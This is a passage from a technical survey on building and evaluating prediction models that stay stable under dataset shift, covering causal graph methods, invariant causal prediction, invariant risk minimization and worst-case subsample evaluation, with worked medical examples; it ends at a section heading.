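The interventional predictor gets its advantage from blood pressure, which is an effect of the disease. Stable predictors don't have to be causal. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which the causal predictor is wrong 20% of the time in every environment. Adding an unstable variable reduces the error to 1% and 4% in two training environments but raises it to 49% in a new one. A predictor that uses only one effect of the outcome is wrong 3%, 5% and 4% of the time in the same three environments. That effect copies the outcome in 90% of cases and an unstable variable in the rest. So $P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{effect})$ is not strictly stable, but the error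 can't exceed 10% whatever value the unstable variable takes.

### A worked case with test results

Suppose 10% of patients are ill. Doctors order a test for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, and it comes back positive for 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones who take it. The ordering policy is the unstable part. When a patient has an ordered, positive test, the ordinary model multiplies all three mechanisms and gives a probability of illness of

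$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.072}{0.090} = 0.8.$$

The interventional model drops the ordering terms:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5.$$

This is the answer a model would learn at a hospital that chose whom to test by coin toss, and it is right wherever doctors test ill and healthy patients at the same rate. Where the old policy continues, 80% of these patients are ill, and the model understates their risk because it does not account for the doctor's suspicion. A model that only conditions has to drop both the order and the result, so it predicts 0.1 for everyone.

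A developer can also replace the ordering policy instead of deleting it. Replacing it is a counterfactual operation. For example, a hospital might test almost nobody, and test healthy patients 7/3 as often as ill ones. A model trained there would predict a probability of illness of 0.3 after a positive test, 0.005 after a negative one and 0.1 without a test. The table compares the four models by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). A lower score is better.

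| Model | Old policy | Everyone tested | 20% of ill and 80% of healthy tested | Worst case over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.041 | 0.072 | 0.126 | 0.154 |
| Always 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Interventional | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| Replaced policy | 0.068 | 0.062 | 0.084 | 0.090 |

The interventional distribution is stable by definition, but the interventional model's Brier score still nearly doubles between the old policy and the worst one. Its worst score is higher than the worst score from predicting 0.1 for everyone. No model can have a worst score below 0.09, because a hospital might test nobody, and the best prediction there is 0.1 for everyone, which scores 0.09. The replaced-policy model has a worst score of 0.09 and beats the constant prediction wherever doctors order any tests. But it does worse than the interventional model under the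 old policy and when everyone is tested.

### The graph surgery estimator

With more variables, finding a usable interventional distribution by hand is hard. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, automate the search with the graph surgery estimator. In their example, a model diagnoses lung cancer $T$ from chest pain $C$ and aspirin use $A$. Smoking, which isn't in the data, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but prescribing habits vary. Conditioning on either aspirin or chest pain leaves an unstable path open, so variable selection leaves only $P(T)$. Intervening on aspirin gives $P(T)\,P(C \mid T, A)$, which uses both aspirin and chest pain.

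The estimator starts from the graph and a list of the variables with unstable mechanisms. For each subset of the remaining inputs, it runs an existing identification algorithm, which either writes the interventional distribution in terms of the training distribution or fails. It keeps the successful result with the lowest loss on held-out training data. The estimator can also intervene on the outcome, so it sometimes works when the outcome's mechanism is unstable, a case where no selection of variables is stable. In the cancer example, it would then use $P(C \mid T, A)$ alone and give cancer and no cancer equal prior probabilities.

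Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that any predictor the procedure returns is stable, and that if the procedure fails, no stable interventional predictor exists. They also prove that it solves every problem that variable selection can solve, and some others. If the procedure fails, a developer may still be able to bound a predictor's risk. Jalaldoust and colleagues compute the worst risk over all causal models consistent with the graph and the training data, then search for the predictor that minimizes it.

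These proofs assume that the graph is right. On real data, where the graph was a guess, the results were mixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, using 17,379 hourly records and treating each season as an environment. The graph surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of eight tests. They note that it tended to have the lowest error in the seasons where ordinary regression did badly, and attribute this to its stability. However, ordinary regression had its highest error in the third season of the second year, and there the graph surgery estimator did worst of the four methods, with an error of 54.8 against 46.7 to 48.2 for the others.

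### Using counterfactual values

Counterfactual values are practical when the unstable influence comes from a variable that the hospital has recorded, such as treatment. In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) estimate what a patient's blood pressure would have been without treatment by fitting an equation for blood pressure and subtracting the treatment's estimated effect. This requires that the effects of different causes add up, which would not hold for a drug that works only in severe disease.

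Subbaswamy and Saria tried the same approach on 27,633 hospital patients, of whom 388 had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The measurement was a blood-clotting test, which treatments such as anticoagulants also affect. To create a shift, they removed most of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, so that treatment became a misleading sign of sepsis. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which penalises false alarms heavily when a disease is rare. The ordinary model's score fell from 0.45 on data with this distortion to 0.24 on data without it, while the adjusted model's fell from 0.38 to 0.30.

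The adjustment can also make predictions worse. In a simulation, as the noise in the counterfactual values increased, the adjusted model eventually did worse at the new hospital than the unstable model it was meant to improve on, because the noise had destroyed the information in the original measurement too.

### The best worst case or the best average

Subbaswamy and colleagues compared all three kinds of stable predictor on records of 278,947 emergency department visits at their institution's hospital. The models predicted sepsis, which occurred in about 2% of visits, from vital signs, age, gender and a blood test for lactate. Doctors ordered the lactate test in 11% of visits, and more often for patients with sepsis, so the order itself was evidence of sepsis, even without the result. The unstable edge in the causal graph was the one from sepsis to the test order.

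To imitate hospitals with other habits, they fitted a model of the ordering policy and changed its coefficient for sepsis to 100 different values. For each value they reweighted the test patients, so that patients whose orders were typical of the new policy counted for more. They then compared four logistic regressions:

- The unstable model used every input.
- The conditional model left out lactate and whether doctors had ordered it.
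- The interventional model used every input, but weighted each training patient by one over the probability of the ordering decision that the patient received.
- The counterfactual model alternated between finding the ordering policy that hurt it most and improving its predictions under that policy.

All three stable models beat the unstable one once the link between sepsis and testing had weakened enough or reversed. By Brier score, the counterfactual model's error was almost the same under every policy, and its worst case was the best of any model, though only slightly better than the interventional model's. The interventional model improved noticeably under some policies where the counterfactual model did not, so it may be the better choice on average. By log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, the counterfactual model was strictly worse than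 the interventional one.

The simulated hospitals differed in exactly the edge that the models were built to handle. The experiment therefore helps in choosing between stable models when the graph is right, but it provides little evidence about how often a graph is right. The 100 evenly spaced coefficients also do not represent real hospitals. Anyone who wants the best average performance has to decide how common each policy is, and a proactive developer usually lacks the information to do so.

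The ranking changes under log loss because of how the counterfactual model is trained. The worst-case problem is a game in which the developer picks a predictor and an imaginary opponent picks the environment. For a bounded loss such as the Brier score, Subbaswamy and colleagues show that the developer should pick the optimal predictor for the hardest environment, meaning the one where the optimal predictor's expected loss is highest. They trained the counterfactual model with the Brier score, and the hardest environment under that score may not be the hardest under log loss.

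*Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting* (van Ommen, 2019) shows why with a small example. In medical terms, half of all patients have a disease, and an unknown policy determines who gets a drug. Patients whose treatment doesn't match their condition (ill and untreated, or healthy and treated) are always in pain, and so are half of the others. A patient without pain is easy to diagnose, because they must be ill if treated and healthy if untreated.

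Let $\alpha$ be the share of patients whose treatment matches their condition, the same among the ill and the healthy. The opponent prefers a low $\alpha$, so that few patients are free of pain, but also wants illness to be as uncertain as possible among patients in pain. Their probability of illness is 0.5 only when $\alpha = 2/3$. The best compromise depends on how quickly the loss drops as this probability moves away from 0.5. Moving it to 0.4 lowers the smallest achievable Brier score by 4%, but the smallest achievable log loss by only 2.9%. The opponent therefore chooses a lower $\alpha$ under log loss, about 0.553, than under the Brier score, 0.586. For a treated patient in pain, the worst-case model predicts illness with probability 0.38 if the developer chose log loss and 0.41 if they chose the Brier score. The interventional model, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$, predicts 0.33.

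### When the graph is wrong or unknown

All of these methods can fail if the graph is wrong. A missing arrow can hide an open path through an unstable edge. A reversed arrow can turn a chain into a common effect, so that conditioning on the middle variable opens the path instead of closing it.

Marking the wrong edge is just as harmful. In the test-ordering example, suppose the new hospital tests everyone, but 30% of its patients are ill instead of 10%. A patient with a positive test is then ill with probability $0.27/0.34 = 0.79$. The interventional model still predicts 0.5, because its builder did not mark the frequency of illness as something that could change. The ordinary model happens to be almost exactly right, with a prediction of 0.8.

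If experts can't supply the whole graph, data can narrow down the possibilities. Conditional independence tests identify an equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same independences. A developer could build a stable model for each graph in the class, but would then need data from a new environment to choose among the models. A more cautious approach is to use only the relationships that are stable in every graph in the class.

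I-SPEC, the method that Subbaswamy and Saria introduced in 2020, does this. It pools data from several environments, adds the environment as a variable, and learns a partial graph in which some arrowheads remain undecided. The partial graph shows which mechanisms may have changed between the environments. The developer decides which of these changes the model should withstand, and I-SPEC searches for an interventional distribution that is stable under them in every graph in the class. (Invariant risk minimization also learns from several environments, but doesn't let the developer choose the shifts.)

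Learning the graph requires further assumptions. I-SPEC assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel out. The search is also slow, since even 18 inputs have 262,144 subsets. If it finds no stable interventional distribution, one may still exist, because nobody had proved the identification algorithm complete for partial graphs. When the graph is known, a failure of graph surgery does prove that none exists.

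Subbaswamy and Saria tested I-SPEC by predicting death among 24,787 intensive care patients from three hospitals. The mechanisms of twelve variables might have differed between the hospitals. They chose to protect against changes in only two, the type of admission and the time of day of lab tests. They reasoned that a change in bicarbonate levels, for example, could reflect a real difference in treatment, which ought to affect the prediction. The table gives the median AUC of models trained at Hospital 1.

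| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, all inputs | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protected against all 12 possible changes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Protected against the two chosen changes | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Protecting against everything reduced accuracy far more than the shift itself did. Even at Hospital 3, the unstable model beat the fully protected one by 0.08. The model with two protections was the best at both new hospitals, but by only 0.01 and 0.02, and the test favored it. Subbaswamy and Saria had simulated the lab-time variable so that its link with death reversed between Hospital 1 and Hospital 3, and lab time was one of the two variables they chose to protect against. They also learned the graph from all three hospitals' data, so data from Hospitals 2 and 3 influenced which inputs the model could use.

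## Finding stable relationships from several datasets

I-SPEC uses several datasets to learn part of a causal graph and then works from the graph. A developer can also skip the graph and search the datasets directly for relationships that hold in all of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, showed how to do this with a statistical guarantee. They start from the old observation that $P(Y \mid \text{direct causes})$ is the same in every environment if nothing interferes with the mechanism that produces the outcome $Y$. They test which sets of variables give a conditional distribution of $Y$ that is stable across environments, and infer the causes from those sets.

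### Invariant causal prediction

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, such as 5%.
2. For every subset $S$ of the inputs, test whether $P(Y \mid S)$ is the same in all environments. Include the empty set, for which this means testing whether $P(Y)$ is the same.
3. Keep each subset that the test does not reject.
4. Report the variables that belong to all of these subsets.

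In the linear version, a subset passes if regressing $Y$ on it gives the same coefficients and error variance in every environment. One test fits the regression to all but one environment and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than sampling noise would explain, then repeats this for each environment. A faster test fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of its errors between environments.

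In the blood-marker example, $X_1$ is exposure, $Y$ is severity and $X_2$ is the marker. Suppose the data come from two laboratories, one with $b = 1$ and one with $b = -1$, and there is enough data that the tests make no errors. The result depends on whether the distribution of exposure also differs between the laboratories.

| Subset | Exposure has variance 1 at both | Exposure has variance 1 at one, 4 at the other |
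|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Passes: $Y$ has variance 2 at both | Fails: $Y$ has variance 2 and 5 |
| $\{X_1\}$ | Passes: slope 1, error variance 1 | Passes: slope 1, error variance 1 |
| $\{X_2\}$ | Fails: slopes 2/3 and −2/3 | Fails: slopes 2/3 and −5/6 |
| $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | Fails: the marker's weight is 1/2 and −1/2 | Fails: the marker's weight is 1/2 and −1/2 |
| Reported causes | None | $X_1$ |

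When exposure has the same distribution at both laboratories, the empty set and $\{X_1\}$ both pass, and they have no variable in common, so the method reports nothing. This is the right answer because the two datasets could look exactly the same if severity caused exposure instead of the other way round, so they can't establish that $X_1$ is a cause. When the distribution of exposure differs between the laboratories, the empty set fails and $X_1$ is in every subset that passes.

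(With equally large samples, the faster test would also keep $\{X_1, X_2\}$ in both cases. The marker's two opposite relationships cancel in the pooled data, so the pooled regression gives it a weight of zero. This doesn't change either answer.)

Peters and colleagues prove that if $S^*$ is the true set of causes and $\hat S$ is the reported one, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

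The guarantee holds because $S^*$ is one of the subsets in step 2 and passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever it passes, step 4 removes every variable outside it. Wrong decisions about the other subsets can't add a false cause, so the procedure needs no correction for the number of tests. However, the guarantee doesn't limit how many causes the procedure misses, and reporting no causes always satisfies it.

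The guarantee also requires that the outcome's mechanism stay the same across environments. Anything else may differ, and the analyst doesn't need to know what changed or where. But if the frequency of the outcome itself changes, the procedure finds no stable subset of predictors. In the breast-mass datasets, disease causes the image and the proportion of malignant masses varies widely, so neither $P(Y)$ nor $P(Y \mid \text{sign})$ is stable and every subset fails. If the tests are valid, this is at least a warning that the assumption of an unchanged mechanism is wrong.

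The basic version also assumes that no unrecorded variable influences both the outcome and its causes. Peters and colleagues describe a weaker test for cases where such a variable exists but has the same distribution in every environment. It checks whether any coefficients give the errors the same distribution across environments. Ordinary regression can't find those coefficients, so the test is much harder to compute.

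Environments can be separate hospitals or experiments, but an analyst can also create them by splitting one dataset on a variable that the outcome does not influence, such as one recorded before the outcome occurred. Splitting on the outcome itself, or on one of its effects, can destroy the relationship the analyst is looking for.

### What a collection of environments can reveal

With only one environment, the method always reports no causes, because there is no other environment to compare it with. With unlimited data, adding environments can only enlarge the set of reported causes or leave it unchanged, since a new environment can make more subsets fail but can't make a failed subset pass.

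How much an environment helps depends on what changed in it. Changing $b$ alters an effect of the outcome, which rules out $X_2$ as a cause but does not help confirm $X_1$. The procedure can confirm a cause only if $P(Y)$ differs between environments, because otherwise the empty set passes. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the procedure finds all the causes in linear models with normal noise if there is an undisturbed environment and, for every input, another in which an experimenter has fixed that input alone at a value other than its usual mean. One such change is enough to find them all if every other cause of $Y$ has an arrow into the cause that is fixed, except when coefficients happen to cancel.

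The procedure can miss causes whose effects cancel, even when the environments are quite different. Suppose $Y = A + B + \text{noise}$ and $B = -A + \text{noise}$, where $A$ and the noise in $B$ have the same distribution, with mean zero. An experimenter sets $A$ to zero in one environment and $B$ to zero in another. Zero is each variable's usual mean, so the theorem doesn't apply. $Y$ has the same distribution in these two environments and in a third where the system is undisturbed. The empty set therefore passes, and the procedure reports no causes, although $A$ and $B$ are both causes. Bühlmann says the known conditions for finding every cause are far from a complete account of when it is possible.

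The choice of test also matters, because slopes can match when error variances differ. Suppose two laboratories have the same distribution of exposure, but $b = 1$ at the first and $b = 0.5$ at the second. The slope of $Y$ on the marker is 2/3 at both, but the error variance is 2/3 at the first and 4/3 at the second. A test that compared only slopes would pass $\{X_2\}$. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example.

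When there are few data, a test often passes unstable subsets. In the right-hand column of the table, the variance of $Y$ is 2 at one laboratory and 5 at the other. A standard F-test at the 5% level would detect this difference only about a quarter of the time with 10 patients from each laboratory, but more than 99% of the time with 100 from each.

Such a miss is harmless to invariant causal prediction in one sense, because keeping an extra subset can only shorten the list of causes. But it can harm a developer who builds a predictor on a subset that passed. Suppose the two laboratories have $b = 1$ and $b = 0.8$. The best weights on exposure and marker are then 0.50 and 0.50 at the first, and 0.61 and 0.49 at the second. A few dozen patients from each would rarely reveal the difference, so $\{X_1, X_2\}$ would usually pass, and a predictor built on it would fail badly at $b = -1$. Before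 relying on a passed test, the developer should work out how large a difference the test could have detected.

### The cost of the search

With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets to test, and with 40 about a trillion. The search can stop early if the empty set passes, or if two subsets that pass have no variable in common, because the answer must then be empty. Identifying a cause generally requires the full search. An analyst can reduce the work by assuming a maximum number of causes, or by first discarding irrelevant variables with an ordinary regression on the pooled data.

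Gu and colleagues prove that no fast method works in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is true even when there are only two environments, the models are linear, and the analyst knows all the variances and covariances exactly. The task is only to decide whether any subset of the variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments.

Their proof translates logical formulas into pairs of covariance matrices so that a formula has a solution exactly when a stable subset exists. Deciding whether such formulas have solutions is NP-hard, so a fast way to find stable subsets would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The problem stays hard even when the data are sufficient to determine the right answer, when each variable is correlated with only a few others, and when the unstable subsets differ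 widely between environments. Data from more patients would not help, since the proof already assumes unlimited data.

This worst-case result means that any method that is always fast must sometimes fail or must assume something more about the data. It doesn't show that a typical medical dataset with 40 variables is intractable. In ordinary variable selection, fast approximations can still predict well when they choose the wrong variables. Gu and colleagues show that in this problem, reasonable prediction error is also hard to guarantee.

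### Penalties that stop short of full invariance

Even when the search succeeds, the fully invariant predictor may leave out useful information. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates cows from camels. In one set of photographs, 95% of the animals have the expected background (grass for cows, sand for camels), and in another set 70% do. An invariant model does not use the background because the percentage varies. Leaving it out is best if the expected background never appears in the new photographs, but using it would improve predictions wherever the expected background appears more than half the time.

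Their own method therefore adds a penalty to the pooled squared error. It penalizes a variable's coefficient more heavily the more that predictions using the variable differ between environments. A small penalty gives nearly ordinary regression, and a large enough one gives exactly the causal predictor under additional assumptions. A separate setting limits the computation, and a low value is enough only if the variables have a suitably simple structure.

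Anchor regression makes a similar compromise for shifts in averages. It chooses the linear predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over mean shifts whose squared size is up to $\gamma$ times that in the training data. If $m$ is again the average error at a patient's hospital, this risk equals

$$\text{training risk} + (\gamma - 1)\,E[m^2],$$

so for $\gamma > 1$ it is ordinary regression with a penalty on errors that a whole hospital has in common. As $\gamma$ grows, the penalty forces these shared errors towards zero.

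For an example, let $b = 1$ at every laboratory, but suppose that half the laboratories read the marker 1 unit too high and the other half 1 unit too low. Anchor regression then gives

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)X_1 + X_2}{2+\gamma}.$$

The table shows its mean squared error when calibration errors in new laboratories are the same size as in training, twice as large, or five times as large.

| Predictor | Errors of ±1, as in training | Errors of ±2 | Errors of ±5 |
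|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression ($\gamma = 1$) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| $\gamma = 4$ | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| $\gamma = 25$ | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| $X_1$ alone ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In each column, the best value of $\gamma$ is the square of the calibration error. A developer who expects errors at most twice as large as in training should choose $\gamma = 4$, and would lose accuracy by using $X_1$ alone.

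The penalty depends only on differences in averages. If the laboratories have $b = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ and every variable has mean zero at both, every linear predictor has an average error of zero at both. The penalty is then zero for any coefficients, so anchor regression is the same as ordinary regression and gives the marker a weight of 0.44.

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) extends causal regularization using variances and covariances. The extended method needs two environments with finite variances, and any mechanism may have changed between them. Unlike anchor regression, it does not require a recorded anchor or a linear model with additive shifts. It also drops the requirements of earlier versions of causal regularization, which needed a linear system and one undisturbed environment.

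The method first finds the coefficients $\beta^*$ at which the difference between the two environments' risks is flat, meaning that its gradient is zero. Let $G_\Delta$ be the difference between the environments in the average products of the inputs with one another, and $Z_\Delta$ the difference in the average products of the inputs with $Y$. Then $\beta^*$ solves $G_\Delta \beta^* = Z_\Delta$. The method then minimizes

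$$\frac{R_1(\beta) + R_2(\beta)}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,(\beta - \beta^*)^\top |G_\Delta|\,(\beta - \beta^*),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two risks and $|G_\Delta|$ is $G_\Delta$ with its negative eigenvalues made positive. At $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary regression on both datasets, and as $\gamma$ grows the solution moves to $\beta^*$. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the expression is exactly the worst-case risk over a set of distributions around the two training environments. The set extends further in the directions in which those environments differ, and $\gamma$ controls how far.

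This guarantee does not imply that the coefficients $\beta^*$ are causal. For them to be causal, the mean of the outcome given its causes must also be the same in both environments, and so must the average product of each input with the causal residual (the outcome minus the prediction from its causes). If $G_\Delta$ is invertible as well, $\beta^*$ is unique.

The marker example shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose $b = 1$ at both laboratories, but the variance of exposure rises from 1 to 4 and the variance of the marker's noise from 1 to 3. Both conditions hold, and solving for $\beta^*$ correctly gives a weight of 1 on exposure and 0 on the marker. If instead only $b$ changes, from 1 to −1, the second condition fails, because the average product of the marker with the causal residual is $b$. The solution is then $2X_1$, which has an error of 2 at both laboratories, no better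 than always predicting 0. Ordinary regression on equal amounts of data from both laboratories gives exactly $X_1$ here, and raising $\gamma$ makes the predictor worse. The theorem is still true, but the distributions it covers are not the ones that further changes in $b$ would produce.

### Invariant risk minimization

All these methods need inputs that mean something individually. The inputs to a chest X-ray model are pixels, and no subset of pixels is a cause of pneumonia or a stable sign of it. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for such data. Instead of selecting variables, the model learns a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw inputs into features, and a predictor $w$ that uses the features. Training minimizes the total risk over the training environments, under the constraint that $w$ is the best possible predictor from those features in each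 environment separately:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint is meant to rule out features such as image style, whose best use differs between hospitals, and allow features such as the shape of a lung opacity. For squared error, the constraint means that $E[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$ is the same in every environment. It allows the noise in $Y$ to vary, whereas invariant causal prediction would reject the true causes if the noise varied.

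The constraint is hard to optimize, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They fix $w$ as multiplication by 1 and add

$$\lambda \sum_e \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

to the training loss. The gradient in this term measures whether multiplying all predictions by a slightly different number would reduce the loss in environment $e$. The averaging predictor $(X_1 + X_2)/2$ passes this check at $b = 1$, but at $b = -1$ the best multiplier is −1, so the penalty is positive. $X_1$ alone passes at both.

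The first difficulty is that two environments may be too few to rule out an unstable predictor. If exposure has variance 0.5 and the training laboratories have $b = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the predictor $0.21X_1 + 0.57X_2$ also satisfies the constraint at both. IRM selects it over $X_1$ because its average training error is 0.75, against 1 for $X_1$. At $b = -1$, however, its error is 3.74. Data from a third laboratory with another value of $b$ would rule it out.

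Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derive how many training environments IRM needs in a classification model where some hidden features have a stable relationship with the label and $d_e$ others do not. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, the best solution to the IRM problem is the correct invariant predictor if and only if there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, some combination of the unstable features has the same best weight in every training environment. Finding one means solving one equation per environment with $d_e$ unknowns, which is possible when the equations don't outnumber the unknowns. The combination appears invariant and lowers the training risk. A collection of X-rays from three hospitals probably has more than three unstable features, which is too many to meet this threshold.

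For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training data and behaves like an ordinary model everywhere else. When there are many unstable features, its penalty is close to zero, so it scores almost as well on the training objective as the correct predictor. But if the unstable relationships reverse in an environment far enough from the training ones, it can be wrong on almost every case. Their theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training a neural network would find it. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee for the penalty, and they extend the result to several related objectives.

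Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that IRM can fail in a way that more environments don't necessarily fix. They simplified Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment with coloured images of digits, so that each case has a label of 1 or −1 and two clues, shape and colour. Shape matches the label in 90% of cases in every environment. Colour matches it in 80% and 75% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% in a new one. In the new environment, ordinary training had a loss of 0.28, and a predictor that used only shape had a loss of 0.18. IRM with a linear $w$ had a loss of 0.38, because it relied on colour even more than ordinary training did.

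This happens because linear IRM checks only a single multiplier. When shape and colour agree, its predictor outputs about 0.96, while the average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When they disagree, it outputs 0.29 in the direction of the shape, while the averages in that direction are 0.38 and 0.50. The predictor is too confident in the first group and not confident enough in the second, and these errors balance so that multiplying all its outputs by the same number would not help. The original constraint, with an unrestricted $w$, would check each group separately and reject this predictor. Adding any number of training environments in which colour matches the label more than 72% of the time does not change the result.

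Linear IRM did work with the percentages from the original experiment, where colour was a better clue than shape in training. Its loss in the new environment was 0.375, against 0.985 for ordinary training. But small errors in the data can make it fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which linear IRM finds the right predictor and changed the percentages by half a point or less to imitate sampling error. Linear IRM with the constraint enforced exactly then always predicted 0. A moderate $\lambda$ makes the method less sensitive to such errors, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose one.

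A stable $P(Y \mid \text{features})$ may also be the wrong target. In Wang and Veitch's classification, it is the right one when the stable part of the inputs consists of the outcome's causes, which is not the case for their retinal photographs. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to infer the right target from the data. As their method learns to predict, it measures how badly a representation violates each of three kinds of invariance and gives more weight to the kind it can satisfy without losing predictive information. To identify the right kind, it needs environments that differ in $P(X)$, in $P(X \mid Y)$ and in $P(Y \mid X)$, so hospitals that differ only in their scanners may not be enough.

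## Stress-testing a finished model with a single dataset

A regulator or hospital judging a finished model usually can't retrain it, and may have labelled data from only one place. It can still estimate how the model would perform if some kinds of patients became more common. Suppose a model makes most of its errors on patients who had a certain lab test. Its error rate will probably be higher at a hospital that tests more people. If the existing records include enough tested patients, the reviewer can estimate how much higher by giving those patients more weight.

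### The worst-case subsample

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, turn this idea into a search for the most harmful change. The reviewer first sorts the variables into three groups:

- The immutable variables $Z$ keep the distribution they have in the data.
- The mutable variables $W$ may change their distribution given $Z$.
- The dependent variables $V$ are all the others. Their distribution given $W$ and $Z$ stays the same.

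The joint distribution is then $P(Z)\,P(W \mid Z)\,P(V \mid W, Z)$, and only the middle factor changes. To study how doctors order a test, the reviewer can let $W$ be the order and $Z$ be demographics and disease status. If $W$ contains all the inputs and $Z$ is empty, the change is an ordinary covariate shift.

The reviewer then chooses a fraction $q$ and looks for the subsample of that size with the highest expected loss. Suppose doctors test 20% of patients, and the model's average loss is 0.30 for tested patients, 0.05 for the rest, and 0.10 overall. The worst half of the data contains all the tested patients plus untested patients who make up another 30% of the total, and its loss is 0.15. The worst fifth contains only tested patients, and its loss is 0.30. These subsamples represent hospitals that test 40% and 100% of their patients.

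The immutable variables restrict the search. Suppose half the patients are over 65, and doctors test 30% of these older patients but only 10% of the younger ones. Three quarters of the worst fifth are then over 65, so it represents a hospital with older patients as well as more testing. If age is immutable, the search has to take a fifth of each age group. Tested patients can fill the whole fifth taken from the older group, so its loss is 0.30. They can fill only half of the fifth taken from the younger group, so its loss is 0.175. The worst-case risk is the average of the two losses, about 0.24.

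In general, let $\mu(W,Z)$ be the expected loss among patients with the same $W$ and $Z$, and let $h(W,Z)$, between 0 and 1, be the share of them that the subsample includes. The worst-case risk is

$$R_q = \max_h \; \frac{1}{q}\,E[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[h(W,Z) \mid Z] = q.$$

The constraint keeps the fraction of patients selected the same at every value of $Z$. It also prevents any value of $W$ from becoming more than $1/q$ times as common as before, given $Z$. With $q = 0.2$, for instance, a testing rate can rise at most fivefold.

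The formula uses expected losses because a search over individual losses would only find the model's mistakes. If the loss in the example is an error rate, the model is wrong about 10% of patients. A search over individual patients would select exactly these as the worst tenth and return an error rate of 100%, which has nothing to do with test ordering.

A change in $P(W \mid Z)$ represents a real policy change only if $Z$ includes enough of what influenced the old policy. For example, doctors may order a test because a patient looks ill, but not record how the patient looked. The tested patients in the data would then be sicker than those at a hospital that tests routinely, so giving them more weight would not reproduce that hospital's data. $Z$ should also exclude consequences of the test order, because a new policy would change those too.

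### Estimating the worst-case risk

When $W$ and $Z$ take many values, a direct search over $h$ is impractical. The dual form of the problem replaces it with a search for a cutoff $\eta(Z)$:

$$R_q = \min_\eta \; E\left[\eta(Z) + \frac{1}{q}\,\big(\mu(W,Z) - \eta(Z)\big)_+\right],$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The best cutoff is the value that $\mu$ exceeds for a fraction $q$ of the patients with a given $Z$. The subsample takes the patients above the cutoff, and as many as it needs from those exactly at it. In the example without age, the cutoff for the worst half is 0.05, and the formula gives $0.05 + 2 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.15$.

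The obvious way to estimate $R_q$ is to fit a model of $\mu$, use it to fit $\eta$, and put both into the formula. This works if $W$ and $Z$ take only a few values. Otherwise the reviewer needs flexible machine learning methods, which converge slowly and pull estimates towards the average. For example, if the fitted $\mu$ were 0.25 for tested patients instead of 0.30, the estimated risk of the worst fifth would also be 0.25.

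Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore use a "debiased" estimator, which adds the average difference between actual and predicted loss among the selected patients. Here that is 0.05, which restores the right answer. With the correction, the predicted losses cancel out of the formula, leaving

$$\hat R_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\hat\eta_i + \frac{\hat h_i}{q}\,(\ell_i - \hat\eta_i)\right],$$

where $\ell_i$ is patient $i$'s actual loss and $\hat h_i$ is 1 if the patient's predicted loss is above the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The fitted model of $\mu$ now matters only for the cutoff and for deciding who is in the subsample. The procedure also divides the data into folds and predicts each patient's loss with models fitted to the other folds, so that no patient influences their own prediction.

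If the largest errors in the fitted functions shrink faster than $N^{-1/3}$, the estimator's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, the usual rate for an average, and its confidence intervals are valid. If $W$ takes only discrete values, as a test order does, many patients can be tied at the cutoff, so the procedure adds a tiny amount of random noise to the predicted losses to break the ties.

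### A check against a second hospital

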